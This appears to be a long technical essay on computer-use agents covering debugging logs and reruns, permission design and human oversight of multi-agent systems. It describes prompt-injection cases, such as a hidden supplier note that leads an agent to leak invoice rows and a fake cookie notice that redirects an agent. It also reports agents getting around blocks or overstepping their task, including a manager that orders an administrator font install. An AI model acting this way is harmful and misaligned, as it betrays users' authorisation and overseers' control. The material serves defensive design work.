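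A single loop produces one chronological record, but the record doesn't separate the model's decisions from one another. The model might misread the request, choose a spreadsheet cell and decide that the task is finished, all in one passage of reasoning. An engineer can find that passage and still not know which part of it to fix.

TraceElephant allows a rough comparison between single-agent and multi-agent systems because it includes SWE-Agent, a single agent that writes code. With full logs, the debugging model found the decisive step in 29.6% of SWE-Agent's failures, 30.8% of Magentic-One's and 30.6% of those from a third system that assembles a new team for each task. The tasks differ, but these results give no sign that splitting an agent makes its failures easier or harder to trace.

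### What to record

Logs should contain enough information to reconstruct each component's inputs. In Chen and colleagues' tests, removing the inputs from the logs lowered step accuracy from 30% to 19%, even though all the outputs remained.

| Record | What it helps to find |
|---|---|
| The user's exact request, all prompts, tool lists and software versions | Instructions that changed on the way, and faults in the design |
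| The exact input to every model call, including screenshots, after any trimming | Facts that a component never received |
| Every output, action and tool result | The first wrong claim or action |
| The text and files in each handoff, with sender, receiver and time | Lost details and outdated files |
| Screenshots from before and after each action, with the active program or page | Missed clicks and false reports of success |
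| The checker's evidence and verdict | Errors that the checker could have caught |

Chen and colleagues collected most of this by placing a small program between the agents and the model provider to copy every request and response. This method doesn't require changing the agents' code. Such logs may contain passwords and private documents, so a builder has to restrict access to them.

Simple rules can sort some failures without using a model. *MobileWeave* (2026), which studies phone agents, logs the result of each subgoal check and the page open before every action. If the agent completes one subgoal and moves on but never reaches the page for another, a rule labels the run a "transition failure." The rule works because the researchers specified in advance which page each subgoal requires.

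### Saving the machine

Pakhomov and Nijkamp argue that an engineer can find a possible cause in the log but can confirm it only with a rerun. The engineer restores the system to a point before the suspected error, changes one thing and runs it from there. This requires snapshots of the virtual machine's disk, memory and open programs, ideally taken at every handoff. Each snapshot also needs to include every component's history up to that point.

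A snapshot can look exact and still omit state that affects the rest of the run. Pakhomov and Nijkamp tested this using a scripted agent, with no language model, in an environment where tools failed at random. They saved 24 states and restored each one. At a 20% tool-failure rate, 20 of the 24 continuations differed from the original run, even though the saved files were byte-for-byte identical. The snapshots hadn't recorded the position of the random-number generator, so the tools failed at different moments. Once the snapshots included that position, all 24 continuations matched the original run.

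A builder should compare an unchanged rerun with the original run, because comparing restored copies only with one another can miss a problem. In this experiment, five copies of each state, all started with the same random seed, always matched each other, even when they differed from the original. The comparison has to cover individual steps as well as final results, which never differed here because the script retried until it succeeded.

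A snapshot doesn't restore live websites or online accounts, and a model hosted by another company may respond differently to the same input. In a small test by Pakhomov and Nijkamp, none of four repeated calls to such a model gave the same response, while all 34 calls to a model on a server they controlled did. With a hosted model, the engineer has to compare success rates over many reruns.

### Rerunning with one change

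An engineer can use several models to choose which steps to test. In and colleagues found that one diagnosis from each of three different models matched the experts better than three diagnoses from the same model. On long logs, the best combination of models scored 0.50, compared with 0.44 for three diagnoses from the same model.

In the invoice case, the engineer could restore the machine to just before the planner's handoff and add "with tax" to the instruction. Restoring it to a later point would leave 1,000 in the spreadsheet next to an instruction to enter 1,200, a combination that never occurred in the original run. Other reruns could replace the subagent with a stronger model or give the checker the user's original words.

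A test to find which component caused a failure should change only one thing at a time, including the label that shows where a message came from. Pakhomov and Nijkamp cite a study of mathematics and logic problems in which models were 23 to 93 percentage points more likely to correct a false claim when it appeared to come from a user, a tool or memory than when it appeared as their own reasoning. Moving work to a separate component might therefore change the result even if the content stays the same.

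*Same Tasks, Different Apps* (2026) gives phone agents a ready-made list of subgoals, written without access to the app. If an agent fails without the list but succeeds with it, that list changed the outcome, though another valid list might not have. If the agent fails both times, planning could still be the cause, because the list itself may be wrong.

A single loop allows similar tests. The engineer can edit one step in the history, or add advice, and let the same model continue. Zhang and colleagues did this with the 144 failed runs by Claude Sonnet 4.5, restarting each one just before the step the annotators had blamed. Without any diagnosis, 13.9% of the reruns succeeded, compared with 31.9% when the model had the annotators' diagnosis and suggested correction.

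About one in seven failures disappeared when the agent tried again with no changes, so a single successful rerun is weak evidence that a change worked. Most runs also failed again with the human diagnosis. In 46 of these, the agent avoided the original error but then made a new serious one. Correcting the blamed step often isn't enough to rescue a long run, although the rescue definition implies that it is.

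### How many reruns are enough

The engineer needs two sets of reruns from the same snapshot, one unchanged and one with the change. If a is the success rate without the change and b the rate with it, the approximate number needed in each set is:

n ≈ 7.84 × [a(1 − a) + b(1 − b)] / (b − a)²

To have an 80% chance of detecting a real difference at the usual 5% significance level, the engineer needs about 17 reruns in each set if a change raises success from 10% to 50%, and about 59 if it raises success from 10% to 30%. The approximation behind these numbers is unreliable for very large effects, but four successes out of four against none out of four would happen only about 3% of the time if the change had no effect.

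The no-return definition requires that failure was inevitable, which reruns can never prove. If all 24 reruns from a step fail, the true success rate could still be as high as 14%.

The reruns in *CUADebug* averaged 22 to 28 turns, so two sets of 17 would take around 850 turns for a single failure. A builder might save the full procedure for failures that recur, and just read the log and do a few reruns for the rest.

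Suppose the engineer runs the invoice task 20 times in each condition. It succeeds twice with no change, 18 times with the clearer instruction and 17 times when the checker has the user's original words. Both changes prevent most of the failures, so the reruns don't show whether the planner or the checker caused them. The engineer might still choose to change the checker, which should have the user's original request in any case.

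## Dividing authority among components

Engineers can correct a wrong figure in a spreadsheet, but may not be able to take back a payment or a confidential file sent to a stranger. They therefore have to decide what each component is allowed to do, as well as how well it needs to perform. A single loop is the simplest arrangement and the most exposed, because the same model reads web pages and emails written by strangers and holds every permission the task needs.

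### One model that reads everything and can do everything

In the invoice task, the harness puts the user's request and the text of the invoice page into one history. Prompt injection works because nothing in that history forces the model to treat the page's text differently from the user's.

*Can CaMeLs Talk?* (Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues, 2026) sorts the defences by where they act. Developers can train a model to prioritise the user's instructions, or they can filter and mark outside text before the model reads it. Both methods rely on behaviour the model has learned, so neither gives a guarantee. Developers can also set limits in the software around the model, and these limits hold even when the model has been misled.

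The oldest such limit is least privilege, which *A Theory of Least Autonomy in AI* (2026) traces to the 1970s. It gives every user or program only the permissions its job requires. The errand requires permission to view one invoice and edit one spreadsheet. Least privilege limits the damage a prompt injection can do but doesn't prevent the injection.

A single loop can follow the principle up to a point. The harness can withhold email and the shell, since the errand needs neither. But the model still has to read the invoice page and write to the spreadsheet. Even if the harness grants these permissions one after the other, the page's text is still in the history when the model begins to write. Splitting the agent avoids this, because the component that writes doesn't have to read the page. This is a reason to split an agent even when doing so doesn't raise its success rate.

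### Why a click is harder to govern than "send email"

If an agent sends email by calling a function, send_email(to, subject, body), the harness can read the recipient's address and block the email if the address isn't in the user's contacts. If the agent sends the same email through the screen, the harness receives only something like click(1024, 600). Foerster, Blanchard and colleagues (2026) point out that such a click could log in, delete data or open a malicious site, depending on what is at those coordinates.

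*ceLLMate* (2025), a paper on restricting browser agents, calls this mismatch the semantic gap. In its preliminary experiments, an agent whose navigation command was blocked still reached the page by finding it through a search engine and clicking the result. The *ceLLMate* system therefore applies its rules to the web requests that leave the browser. Foerster and colleagues note that this is hard to copy on a desktop, where no single channel carries every action.

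A rule also has to cover every route to the same result, which *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* (2026) calls complete mediation. Blocking send_email achieves little if the agent can also open the mail program with the mouse. Ordinary computers manage this in layers. For example, the operating system decides which files a browser can write, and the browser decides which cookies each website receives. Agents turn a broad request into low-level actions without such layers in between.

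Having an agent call named functions instead of operating the screen can make it easier to control as well as faster. A general shell doesn't make control easier, since a single command can do almost anything the account allows. A function that writes one number to one spreadsheet cell is much more secure than a mouse or a shell.

### How a split can widen authority

Dividing an agent helps only if the components hold different permissions and the handoffs preserve the limits on what the user authorised. *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (2026) gives an example in which a user authorises a manager agent to summarise the invoices in an inbox. The manager finds a request in the inbox and passes it to a finance subagent without the read-only limit. The payment service receives valid credentials, so it can't detect that the request exceeds the user's authorisation.

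Security researchers call this the confused deputy problem, in which a program uses its authority on behalf of someone who lacks it. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) argues that language models are especially prone to it, because their training generally doesn't teach them to question whether the sender of an instruction has the right to give it.

A system can exceed its scope even when no one is attacking it. In one run of MACU, Koh and colleagues' system, the task was to set a document in Times New Roman. A subagent tried and reported that the machine didn't have the font. The manager then told a second subagent to open a terminal, install a font package with administrator rights, accept the licence agreement if one appeared, and apply the font.

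Koh and colleagues present this run as a successful recovery, and the second subagent did apply the font. It can also be read as a widening of authority, although they don't discuss it that way. The task concerned one document, but the manager ordered a change to the whole machine and agreed in advance to a licence on the user's behalf.

The virtual machine provided administrator rights regardless of how the agent was divided, and a single loop might have typed the same command. But the second subagent received the installation as an explicit order, so it had little reason to ask whether the user would want it. In another run, the task was to install Spotify, so the manager stayed within the request when the app store failed and it switched to the command line. A fixed list of permitted commands can't distinguish the two cases, because whether a command should be permitted depends on the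 task.

MACU's manager also collects screenshots and files from all its subagents, and Koh and colleagues warn that these could include private documents, cookies and credentials. The manager can't click anything itself, but it instructs subagents that can. Because it reads outside content from every machine and indirectly controls every permission, it is in much the same position as a single loop.

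Reviewing each component's permissions separately would miss what it can get other components to do. *A Theory of Least Autonomy in AI* counts this as part of an agent's reach. The paper also assumes that influence can flow both ways along any channel, because a subagent's report can change what the manager does next.

Subagents can also inherit permissions by default. A MACU subtask that continues on the previous subagent's machine keeps every open login. If one subagent signs in to a bank to download a statement, the next still has the bank session, even if it only has to rename the file. *Delegation Without Trust* (2026) lists such overly broad authority as a separate threat because it lets a compromised subagent do damage far outside its task.

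*A Five-Plane Reference Architecture for Runtime Governance of Production AI Agents* (2026) proposes limiting each component to the permissions that everyone in its chain of delegation shares:

A_effective = A_user ∩ A_manager ∩ A_subagent

If a manager has no direct access to files, A_manager has to mean the permissions it may delegate, because otherwise its subagents would have no access either. Suppose the user can view and pay invoices, the manager may delegate only viewing for this task, and the browser subagent's general settings allow both. The subagent can then view invoices but not pay them. Under the same rule, the font installation would have failed unless the user had granted administrator rights for that task. *Delegation Without Trust* adds that every link in the chain should be cryptographically traceable to a permission a person granted.

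Koh and colleagues suggest, but haven't tested, adding safety checks at the points where MACU's manager divides the task, revises the plan and saves files. For example, a check could reject a subtask that visits a forbidden website. The harness would need to enforce these checks, because a manager that has read misleading content can't reliably judge its own instructions.

### A planner that never sees the screen

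Another approach is to keep outside content away from the component that makes the decisions. The programmer Simon Willison proposed in 2023 that builders divide an agent between two models for this purpose, and Google DeepMind's CaMeL (2025) developed the idea into a full system. Nikolaou, Eckhoff and colleagues (2026), in *CaMeLoT*, describe how it works:

1. A privileged planner receives the user's request and a list of tools. It writes the whole plan as a short program.
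2. An interpreter, which is ordinary software, runs the program and makes all the tool calls.
3. When the plan needs a fact from outside text, the interpreter asks a quarantined model, which has no tools. The interpreter stores the answer in a variable that the planner never sees.
4. Each stored value carries a label recording where it came from and who may read it. Before a tool call, the interpreter can check these labels against security rules.

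In a single loop, every action depends on a history that includes outside content (α_t = π(h_t)). In CaMeL, the planner P writes the plan Π from the user's request u and the tool list T alone, and each action then follows from the plan and the stored values v:

Π = P(u, T)  α_t = Π(v_1, …, v_t)

Outside content can affect the values, and through them which branch of the plan runs, but it can't add actions to the plan or reorder them. This guarantee is called control-flow integrity. If the invoice page contains an instruction to send an email, the agent won't send one, because the plan has no step for it.

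The guarantee rules out some useful tasks. Such an agent can't follow the instruction "do what this email asks", because the planner would have to read the email to know which steps to write.

CaMeL was tested on agents that call named functions, where a plan averages about five tool calls. In computer use, the planner has to anticipate what might be on the screen without ever seeing it.

### Observe, verify, act

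Foerster and colleagues adapted CaMeL to computer use as CaMeL-NOVA. Its planner writes a branch for each situation it expects, and each stage of the plan has an observe, a verify and an act step. In the observe step, the quarantined vision model describes the screen, or the plan lists the elements on a page. In the verify step, a language model compares that description with a prediction and returns OK, FAIL or UNKNOWN. In the act step, the interpreter follows the branch written for that answer. If the branch calls for a click, the vision model supplies the coordinates.

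One task was to "browse the natural products database", with no starting screen specified. The plan first gets a description of the screen and tests three predictions: a website is open, the desktop is showing, or the browser is on an empty search page. If a website is open, the plan looks for that site's search box and runs a general web search only if the results look irrelevant. If the desktop is showing, the plan looks for a browser icon and, if that fails, uses the system's program launcher. Each search for a button tries several descriptions, using both the screenshot and the page structure. After each action, the system checks whether the screen changed.

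These plans average 213 lines, 41 tool calls and 40 branches, and roughly half of their steps are fallbacks that don't run on a given attempt. Foerster and colleagues put routines that most tasks share, such as recovering from a failed click, into the planner's standing instructions. With this guidance and the verification step, the system solved 25 of 60 tasks on the first attempt, while an earlier version without them solved four.

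### What isolation costs

The paper's summary reports that CaMeL-NOVA improves small models by up to 19% and retains up to 57% of the performance of frontier models. Both figures compare several attempts by the protected agent with one by the unprotected agent, though the table reports first and repeated attempts separately. UI-TARS 1.5 is the small screen model that UiPath and others have used for grounding.

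| Vision model and tasks | Unprotected, one attempt | CaMeL-NOVA, one attempt | CaMeL-NOVA, best of several |
|---|---|---|---|
| UI-TARS 1.5, 339 OSWorld tasks | 60 (17.7%) | 51 (15.0%) | 77 (22.7%), three attempts |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5, the 109 OSWorld tasks it had solved unprotected | 109 (100%, by selection) | 31 (28.4%) | 62 (56.9%), five attempts |

The 19% is the relative increase from 24.4% to 29.0%. Both figures are UI-TARS results with 30 further tasks counted as successes by default. On a single attempt, the protected system solved nine fewer tasks than UI-TARS alone, even though its planner was a much larger model. Foerster and colleagues describe the best-of-three (pass@3) score as an upper bound.

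The 57% is harder to interpret. The test included only tasks that the unprotected Claude agent had already solved, so that agent scores 100% on them by construction. Agents are inconsistent, and the unprotected agent would probably fail some of those tasks on a second run, which makes the comparison somewhat unfair to CaMeL-NOVA. However, the unprotected agent was limited to 15 steps and scored 37.7% on OSWorld, well below the 58.1% published for the same model with 50 steps. Isolating a frontier model that can take more steps would probably reduce its performance by more than the table shows.

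The choice of vision model hardly mattered. On the 60 tasks that UI-TARS had solved without protection, CaMeL-NOVA solved 39 to 41 within five attempts with each of three vision models. The planner seemed to matter more. On a set of 17 tasks, GPT-5 solved 12 within five attempts, Grok-4 solved ten, and seven other planners solved four to six. But GPT-5 solved only three on its first attempt, against five for Grok-4, so its lead came as much from the variety of its plans as from their quality. Newer planners may do better, but Foerster and colleagues didn't test them.

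CaMeL-NOVA used 1.88 times as many tokens as the unprotected agent on the same 17 tasks. The difference in price is larger, because CaMeL-NOVA generated about 35 times as much output, and providers usually charge more for output than for input.

Foerster and colleagues also adapted Fides, a 2025 system that keeps the planner isolated but has it choose one step at a time. Fides hides every result from the planner, so the planner could not branch. The researchers let it read simple yes-or-no results, but capped the number of steps and how often each result could be reused, to limit how much it could learn about the screen. This version used 29.6 times as many tokens as the unprotected agent because it sent the full history to the planner at every step. It was no more successful than CaMeL-NOVA, solving 20 of the 60 tasks on the first attempt and 40 within five.

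Even with control-flow integrity, false observations can still lead an agent to take the wrong branch of a valid plan. The original CaMeL uses labels and security rules to address problems with data. Foerster and colleagues left these out because such rules depend on details that a click doesn't specify, such as who will receive an email.

A complete plan does have one practical advantage, which is that software can examine it before anything runs. Nikolaou and colleagues' system converts a CaMeL plan into a model of its possible paths and tests rules on all of them. For example, a rule might forbid payments whose recipient or amount came from untrusted text:

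AG(send_money ⇒ ¬(recipient_tainted ∨ amount_tainted))

AG means "in every state on every path". If the plan breaks the rule, the system returns the offending path to the planner for repair. The method rejects some safe plans because it simplifies loops. It also depends on named functions, so it does not detect a payment made by clicking, which involves no send_money call.

### Several protected agents

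Peters-Gill and colleagues show that a team of agents can be unsafe even if every member has this protection. They study systems in which a manager calls subagents as if they were tools, and each subagent treats the manager as its user. Outside text reaches the manager's program as a value that the manager's planner never reads. But the program may insert that value into the instruction it sends to a subagent, whose own planner then reads it as part of a trusted request.

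On the errand, the manager's program might send the file subagent the message "Add this note from the supplier to the March row", followed by the note. The file subagent's planner reads the note before writing its plan, so the note can affect which actions the plan contains. Peters-Gill and colleagues prove that this problem is general. If a system has at least two agents and one tool that returns untrusted content, and its agents can use one call's result in the next, some request will break control-flow integrity for the system as a whole.

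The proposed remedy, multi-CaMeL, gives each handoff two separate channels. One carries the instruction, such as "Add the supplied note to the March row", and the other carries the note as a variable that the subagent's program can use but its planner can't read. The interpreter rejects any instruction that depends on a tool's output, and data keeps its labels when it is handed off.

The researchers tested this with five models on a benchmark of tool-calling tasks, with 949 attempted injections for each model and setting. On average, attacks succeeded 12.9% of the time with no protection, 0.2% with each agent protected separately and 0.0% with multi-CaMeL. The difference between 0.2% and zero is about nine attacks out of more than 4,700. The average without protection comes almost entirely from two older models, GPT-4.1 (36.1%) and Gemini 2.5 Pro (24.6%). GPT-5.5 resisted every attack even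 without protection, but Peters-Gill and colleagues warn against treating it as immune, because participants in a large public competition found ways to mislead every frontier model tested.

Planning ahead, rather than separating the channels, caused most of the loss in usefulness. On 112 industrial maintenance tasks, protecting each agent lowered success by an average of 21.6 points, and multi-CaMeL lowered it by another 3.2. For the two strongest models, GPT-5.5 and Claude Fable 5, the losses were 13.4 and 0.85 points.

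Some failures happened because a subagent couldn't find the requested data and returned something similar, such as figures for a different period. The manager's plan was already fixed, so the manager continued with the wrong data. The same thing could happen on the errand if the browser subagent returned February's invoice and the plan had no step to check the date.

The method covers only tree-shaped teams of agents that call tools, and Peters-Gill and colleagues didn't test it on screens. It would also be hard to combine with a system like MACU, because the method's rules prevent a manager from reading the reports it would need to revise its plan.

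### A separate model that vets actions in Chrome

Google chose a compromise for the agent in its Chrome browser. *Architecting Security for Agentic Capabilities in Chrome* (Parker, 2025) describes a planner that reads web pages in the usual way and proposes one action at a time. A separate model, the User Alignment Critic, decides whether each action serves the user's goal. The critic receives only metadata about the action and no unfiltered web content. If it vetoes an action, the planner gets feedback and tries again. After repeated failures, the planner can return control to the user.

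Chrome also limits which websites the agent can use for each task. The design has one set of sites that the agent can read and another where it can also click and type. A gating function, which has no access to web content either, must approve any addition. On the errand, the invoicing site might be readable and the online spreadsheet writable. The browser can enforce these limits by checking which site each click goes to, without interpreting the click itself. Parker says the first version tracked only the writable set.

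The feature, called auto browse, launched on 28 January 2026, according to Bloomberg's *Google Chrome’s AI Agent Can Now Browse Web on Behalf of Users* (2026). In *Future Mode Part 2*, Berschadski (2026) lists the critic as part of the feature and says CaMeL partly inspired the design. For business users, Chrome also applies each employee's access limits to that employee's agents.

Chrome's planner can respond to whatever appears on the screen, so it avoids most of CaMeL-NOVA's loss of flexibility. But it gives up control-flow integrity, so outside content can still lead the planner to propose an action the user never wanted, and the critic has to catch it. Neither Parker nor Berschadski reports how often the critic stops harmful actions or blocks legitimate ones, so the two designs can't be compared on results.

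The critic's narrow view also limits which mistakes it can find. On the errand, it could veto a click on a payment button, because paying has nothing to do with copying a total. It would probably approve typing the subtotal into the March row, because that action looks like the correct one. Catching that error requires a checker that can read the invoice.

### A permission table for the invoice errand

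The table applies these ideas to a worked example, a request to copy the total with tax from one invoice page into the March row of a budget spreadsheet. Nobody has tested this exact arrangement.

| Component | Can read | Can do | Has no access to |
|---|---|---|---|
| Planner | The user's request, the list of functions and the format of each result | Write the full plan before the run starts, including what to do if a check fails | Screenshots, page text, spreadsheet contents, passwords |
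| Browser subagent | The invoicing site, through a login that can only view invoices | Move around the site and return an invoice number, date, currency and total in fixed fields | Other sites, the spreadsheet, email, payments, the shell |
| File subagent | The budget sheet's labels and March row, and the total as a number | Write one number to one cell, after the harness saves a copy of the file | The web, other files, software installation, administrator rights |
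| Checker | The user's original request, the invoice page and the saved spreadsheet | Return pass, fail or "can't tell" | Any function that writes, the shell, the other components' reasoning |

The harness, the operating system and the accounts have to enforce these limits, because a model can ignore an instruction in its prompt. The view-only login matters most for the browser subagent, which has to click even though the harness can't be sure what each click will do. If a click tries to make a payment, the invoicing site will refuse it because the account lacks permission.

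Fixed fields keep most outside text from being passed to other components. The file subagent receives a number, and the harness can reject anything else. The number can still be wrong, so the checker reads the invoice itself. Because this exposes the checker to outside content too, it is given no power to change anything, and its verdict can only select a branch that the planner has already written. Removing the file editor doesn't make a checker read-only if it keeps a general shell, since most shells can also write files. The fixed list of read-only commands in *VeriCUA* is safer.

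Each permission should expire when its subtask ends, so that a later subagent doesn't inherit the invoicing login. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* adds that withdrawing a permission must interrupt work already under way, and that subagents can keep running after their manager has stopped. If the file subagent needs something its permissions don't cover, such as a font, the system should stop and ask the user instead of passing the request to a component with broader permissions.

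## Keeping people able to supervise and intervene

Asking the user is a safeguard only if the user can judge the request and the answer reaches every component it concerns. A single loop makes both fairly easy. A person can follow its single sequence of actions on the screen, though following several hundred is tedious. A manager gives the supervisor a plan in words, which is much quicker to read. But if the manager starts four subagents on four machines, nobody can watch all the work, and the supervisor has to rely on reports.

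### How often people notice errors

People miss many errors even when they have only one system to check. Magentic-UI is a Microsoft research prototype in which a manager directs separate agents for the web, code and files, with the user as another member of the team. In *Magentic-UI* (Mozannar, Bansal and colleagues, 2025), 12 people tried it for an hour with three tasks running at once. *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues, 2026) reports the accuracy of the results, apparently from the same sessions. Among completed attempts, adding a pizza to a cart went wrong in one of nine, a recipe search in five of ten, and a comparison of aquarium ticket prices in ten of twelve. In six of the aquarium attempts, the agent couldn't find the child price and estimated it. Only three people noticed, and none of them reached the right answer.

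A clearer display didn't solve the problem. Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues built one that listed the agent's assumptions and marked each task requirement with a tick or a cross. Twelve other people each judged eight finished runs, four with this display and four with the ordinary record of steps. Half the runs had wrong answers. The published figures imply that participants caught 13 of 24 wrong answers with each display. The new display helped them find errors faster (230 seconds against 271), but when they missed an error, they were more confident in their verdict (4.8 on a seven-point scale, against 3.6). The ticks may have contributed, because a requirement got a tick whenever the agent had recorded it as met. A manager's list of completed subtasks could mislead a supervisor in the same way.

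*Looks Fine to Me* (Dissanayake, Weerasinghe et al., 2026) found similar overconfidence among 36 people working with a coding agent. Participants fixed 28 of the 71 defects in the agent's programs that automatic checks didn't reveal, and rated their confidence at 4 or 5 out of 5 for 34 of the 43 they missed. They fixed 12 of 24 when the previous task had failed visibly, but only one of 11 when a correct task came between the visible failure and the hidden defect. These numbers are small, but they suggest that a visible failure makes people more careful only briefly. Participants who were better at Python fixed more defects, while experience with agents made no measurable difference. A supervisor therefore seems to need knowledge of the work itself.

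Splitting a task can help by giving people smaller pieces to review. The 17 developers in *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice* (2026) mostly delegated small tasks, which made live monitoring optional and later review easier. That benefit is likely to shrink when a manager component splits the task and combines the results before anyone looks at them.

### Approving a plan

In Magentic-UI, the manager writes a plan in ordinary language and names the agent responsible for each step. The user can edit the plan, ask for changes or accept it, and execution doesn't begin until the user accepts. Plans are short, with a median of two steps on three of the four benchmarks that Mozannar and colleagues used. If the manager later decides it needs a new plan, the user has to approve that one too. The user therefore sees every plan before it runs, but the work waits whenever the user is away.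 Three participants also found it excessive to approve a change they had just requested.

Mozannar and colleagues estimated how much a person's help might improve a system's accuracy by using a language model as a stand-in for the user on 162 questions from GAIA, a test for general assistants. The system answered 30.3% correctly alone and 51.9% with a stand-in that had notes on how to solve each question. It asked for help on only 10% of the questions. But the stand-in also supplied the final answer on 18% of them, when the system had none, so much of the gain may have come from the stand-in's own answers.

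Koh and colleagues' system, MACU, has no step at which a user approves the plan. If the user approved only the first graph, many later changes would go unreviewed, because the manager keeps revising the graph as results arrive. The order to install a font package with administrator rights came from one of these revisions. A builder could instead ask the user to approve limits, such as which accounts and websites the task may use, and let the manager revise the plan within them. The system would need new approval only when a revision went beyond those limits.

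CaMeL-NOVA avoids the problem of later changes because its plan is complete before the run starts. However, few users could check such long, branching code, and the code doesn't show what each click will hit. For example, a plan might include a harmless step for closing cookie notices. Foerster and colleagues show that an advertisement disguised as a cookie notice can exploit this step to send the agent to an attacker's website. A person who approved the plan would have had no way to foresee this.

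### Approving a risky action

Approval requests for single actions are more specific, but they interrupt people more often. Magentic-UI's developers labelled each type of action by whether it can be undone. The user must approve every file upload, scrolling goes ahead automatically, and a separate model decides whether each click needs approval. Half of the 12 participants thought approval was unnecessary for adding an item to a cart, while four wanted it for payments.

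Approval requests tend to become less effective when they are frequent. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 reports of problems with agents and users' files, and user review was a factor in 105 of them. In 80 cases, users had let actions run without asking because they could otherwise face hundreds of prompts per session. In 31, the prompt showed a command but not its effect on the files. Software practitioners in *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026) also described clicking through familiar prompts and skipping review under time pressure.

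In *Habituation at the Gate*, Yu, Jia and colleagues (2026) looked for this effect in 11,429 reviews of code that AI agents had submitted to public projects. The approval rate rose from 30.1% in the first half of each reviewer's history to 36.8% in the second. Reviewers left an average of 1.01 comments per review in their earliest tenth of reviews and 0.79 in their latest tenth. Approval of human-written code fell in the same projects over the same period, so reviewers weren't becoming more lenient in general. But the agents' code may have improved, which would justify some of the extra approvals.

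Even a careful reviewer can't judge a request from the next action alone. *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues, 2026) gives an example in which a user asks an agent to send an auditor only the summary totals from some invoices. Hidden instructions in a supplier's note lead the agent to copy the full invoice rows into report.csv. The agent then asks permission to send the file to the auditor. The recipient and the tool are both allowed, and the file name looks ordinary.

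The researchers had 80 people decide on 12 requests each, half of them harmful. Each person used one of four interfaces.

| What the request showed | Harmful requests approved | Legitimate requests approved | Median time |
|---|---|---|---|
| A short description of the action | 55.0% | 91.7% | 16.3 s |
| The exact details of the action | 43.3% | 90.0% | 23.4 s |
| Those details, the user's original limits and a log in time order | 32.5% | 87.5% | 38.6 s |
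| The same facts, with related events linked and their combined effect stated | 24.2% | 85.8% | 33.2 s |

Most of the improvement came from adding information. The last two interfaces contained the same facts, and the difference between them could be chance (7.9 points after adjustment, with a 95% interval from 19.7 points fewer harmful approvals to 3.8 points more). Even with the last interface, people approved about one in four harmful requests. They were probably more alert than they would be in everyday use, where far fewer than half of requests are harmful.

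Splitting the agent into several components makes the missing context harder to supply. The approval request may come from a subagent whose history contains neither the user's limits nor the file's origin, so the harness has to collect both from other components. When subagents work in parallel, another one could also alter the file after the user approves sending it. Hossain and colleagues tie each approval to the exact details the reviewer saw. In a parallel system, the harness should also check that the file's contents haven't changed.

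Refusals need similar care. *Let the Agent Do It?* points out that agents are designed to look for another way to finish a task after a refusal, which is a problem if the user objected to the action's purpose and not just the method. A manager could unknowingly give the same job to another subagent. The harness should pass each refusal to the manager as a limit on the whole task.

*Agent Reliability Profiles in Financial Services* (2026) suggests checking whether approvals are a real control by recording how long reviewers take and how often they reject or edit a proposal. It also recommends occasionally inserting a faulty proposal, with the action blocked so that a mistaken approval does no harm.

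### Taking over, cancelling and stopping

A person can take over a single loop by pausing it and using the same screen. Magentic-UI works this way even though it has several components, because the components share one browser. When the user intervenes, the system hands over the browser immediately and prompts the user to report any changes. Four study participants wanted to go back to an earlier step, correct it and continue from there, which would require saved copies of the machine.

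When subagents run on separate machines, a user who takes over one screen leaves the others running. If the user signs in to a website on one machine, the login doesn't carry over to the others. The manager may also continue with an outdated plan unless the harness reports what the user changed. A builder can pause every subtask that depends on a machine while the user is controlling it.

Only a divided system lets a user cancel a single subtask, which could mean stopping one faulty search while eleven others continue. In MACU, however, the manager, not the user, cancels subtasks. The manager also looks for extra work whenever a slot is free, so if a builder only added a cancel button for users, the manager might respond by starting a similar subtask. The manager has to receive the cancellation as an instruction not to try again.

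A single loop is the simplest to stop completely because the harness can block the next action, though it must separately end any script the model has already started. In a divided system, stopping the manager may leave its subagents running. An emergency stop should therefore act on the harness, where it can block new actions on every machine, end running scripts and revoke logins. The stop can't recall an email or an order that has already gone out.

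*Agent Reliability Profiles in Financial Services* proposes testing how well a system hands control to a person. The tests measure how quickly the person responds and gains effective control, whether the system preserves its state, and which actions it takes during the delay. Builders of parallel systems should run such a test while every subagent is busy.

### How many agents one person can supervise

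There is no established limit on how many agents one person can supervise at once, and the available evidence comes mostly from programmers. *The Shift to Agentic AI* (2026), which analyses use of OpenAI's coding agent Codex, reports that 28.6% of users inside OpenAI ran five or more agents at once at some point, while about two thirds of outside users never ran two at once. These figures don't show how well anyone supervised the work.

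*ParallelPilot* (Long, Shi and colleagues, 2026) gave 16 developers a tool for planning parallel work and a dashboard that showed which agents needed attention. The average peak number of agents per developer rose from 2.31 to 3.25, and developers completed 63% more tickets per minute. But they didn't feel significantly more in control or more successful at redirecting the agents. The dashboard helped them keep track of progress, which is easier than checking whether the work is right.

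Long and colleagues also cite a study of more than 100 developers in which 94% failed to detect sabotage that a coding agent had inserted. Even with explicit warnings from a monitor, 56% accepted the malicious code.

Approval requests set one rough limit. If N subagents each ask for approval once every T seconds, and a decision takes t seconds, the share of the supervisor's time spent on decisions is:

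share = N × t / T

Suppose each subagent asks for approval every three minutes and the supervisor takes 33 seconds to decide, the median for the last interface in Hossain and colleagues' study. Four subagents would take up 73% of the supervisor's time. Six would need 110%, so requests would pile up until the supervisor rushed or stopped reading them. At 16 seconds per decision, six subagents would need only 53%, but that was the speed at which people approved more than half of the harmful requests.

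Supervisors usually have other work. *Sidekick* (2026) tested people who did arithmetic while a computer-use agent worked on a spreadsheet. Participants did better with the agent than without it. They monitored the spreadsheet for an average of 12.8 seconds with the standard interface and 8.6 seconds with *Sidekick*'s richer updates. Supervision that depends on constant watching is therefore unlikely to work in ordinary use.

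### What Claude Cowork and Claude Code offer

Claude Cowork is Anthropic's agent for office work, such as preparing reports and organising files. According to Anthropic's *Get started with Claude Cowork*, it can divide complex work among parallel subagents. The user can see progress indicators and Claude's reasoning, redirect the task while it runs, and preview the finished files. The guide doesn't describe a separate display or a cancel button for each subagent.

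Cowork has three permission modes, which apply to actions such as using a connector (a link to a service such as Gmail):

- In Manual mode, Claude asks before most actions, apart from tools that the user has chosen to allow always.
- In Auto mode, an automated check reviews most actions and blocks those it considers unsafe. Claude then looks for a safer method or asks the user, and returns to asking about each step if the blocks continue.
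- In Skip mode, Claude goes ahead without approval or automated checks, except for tools that the user has marked "Always ask".

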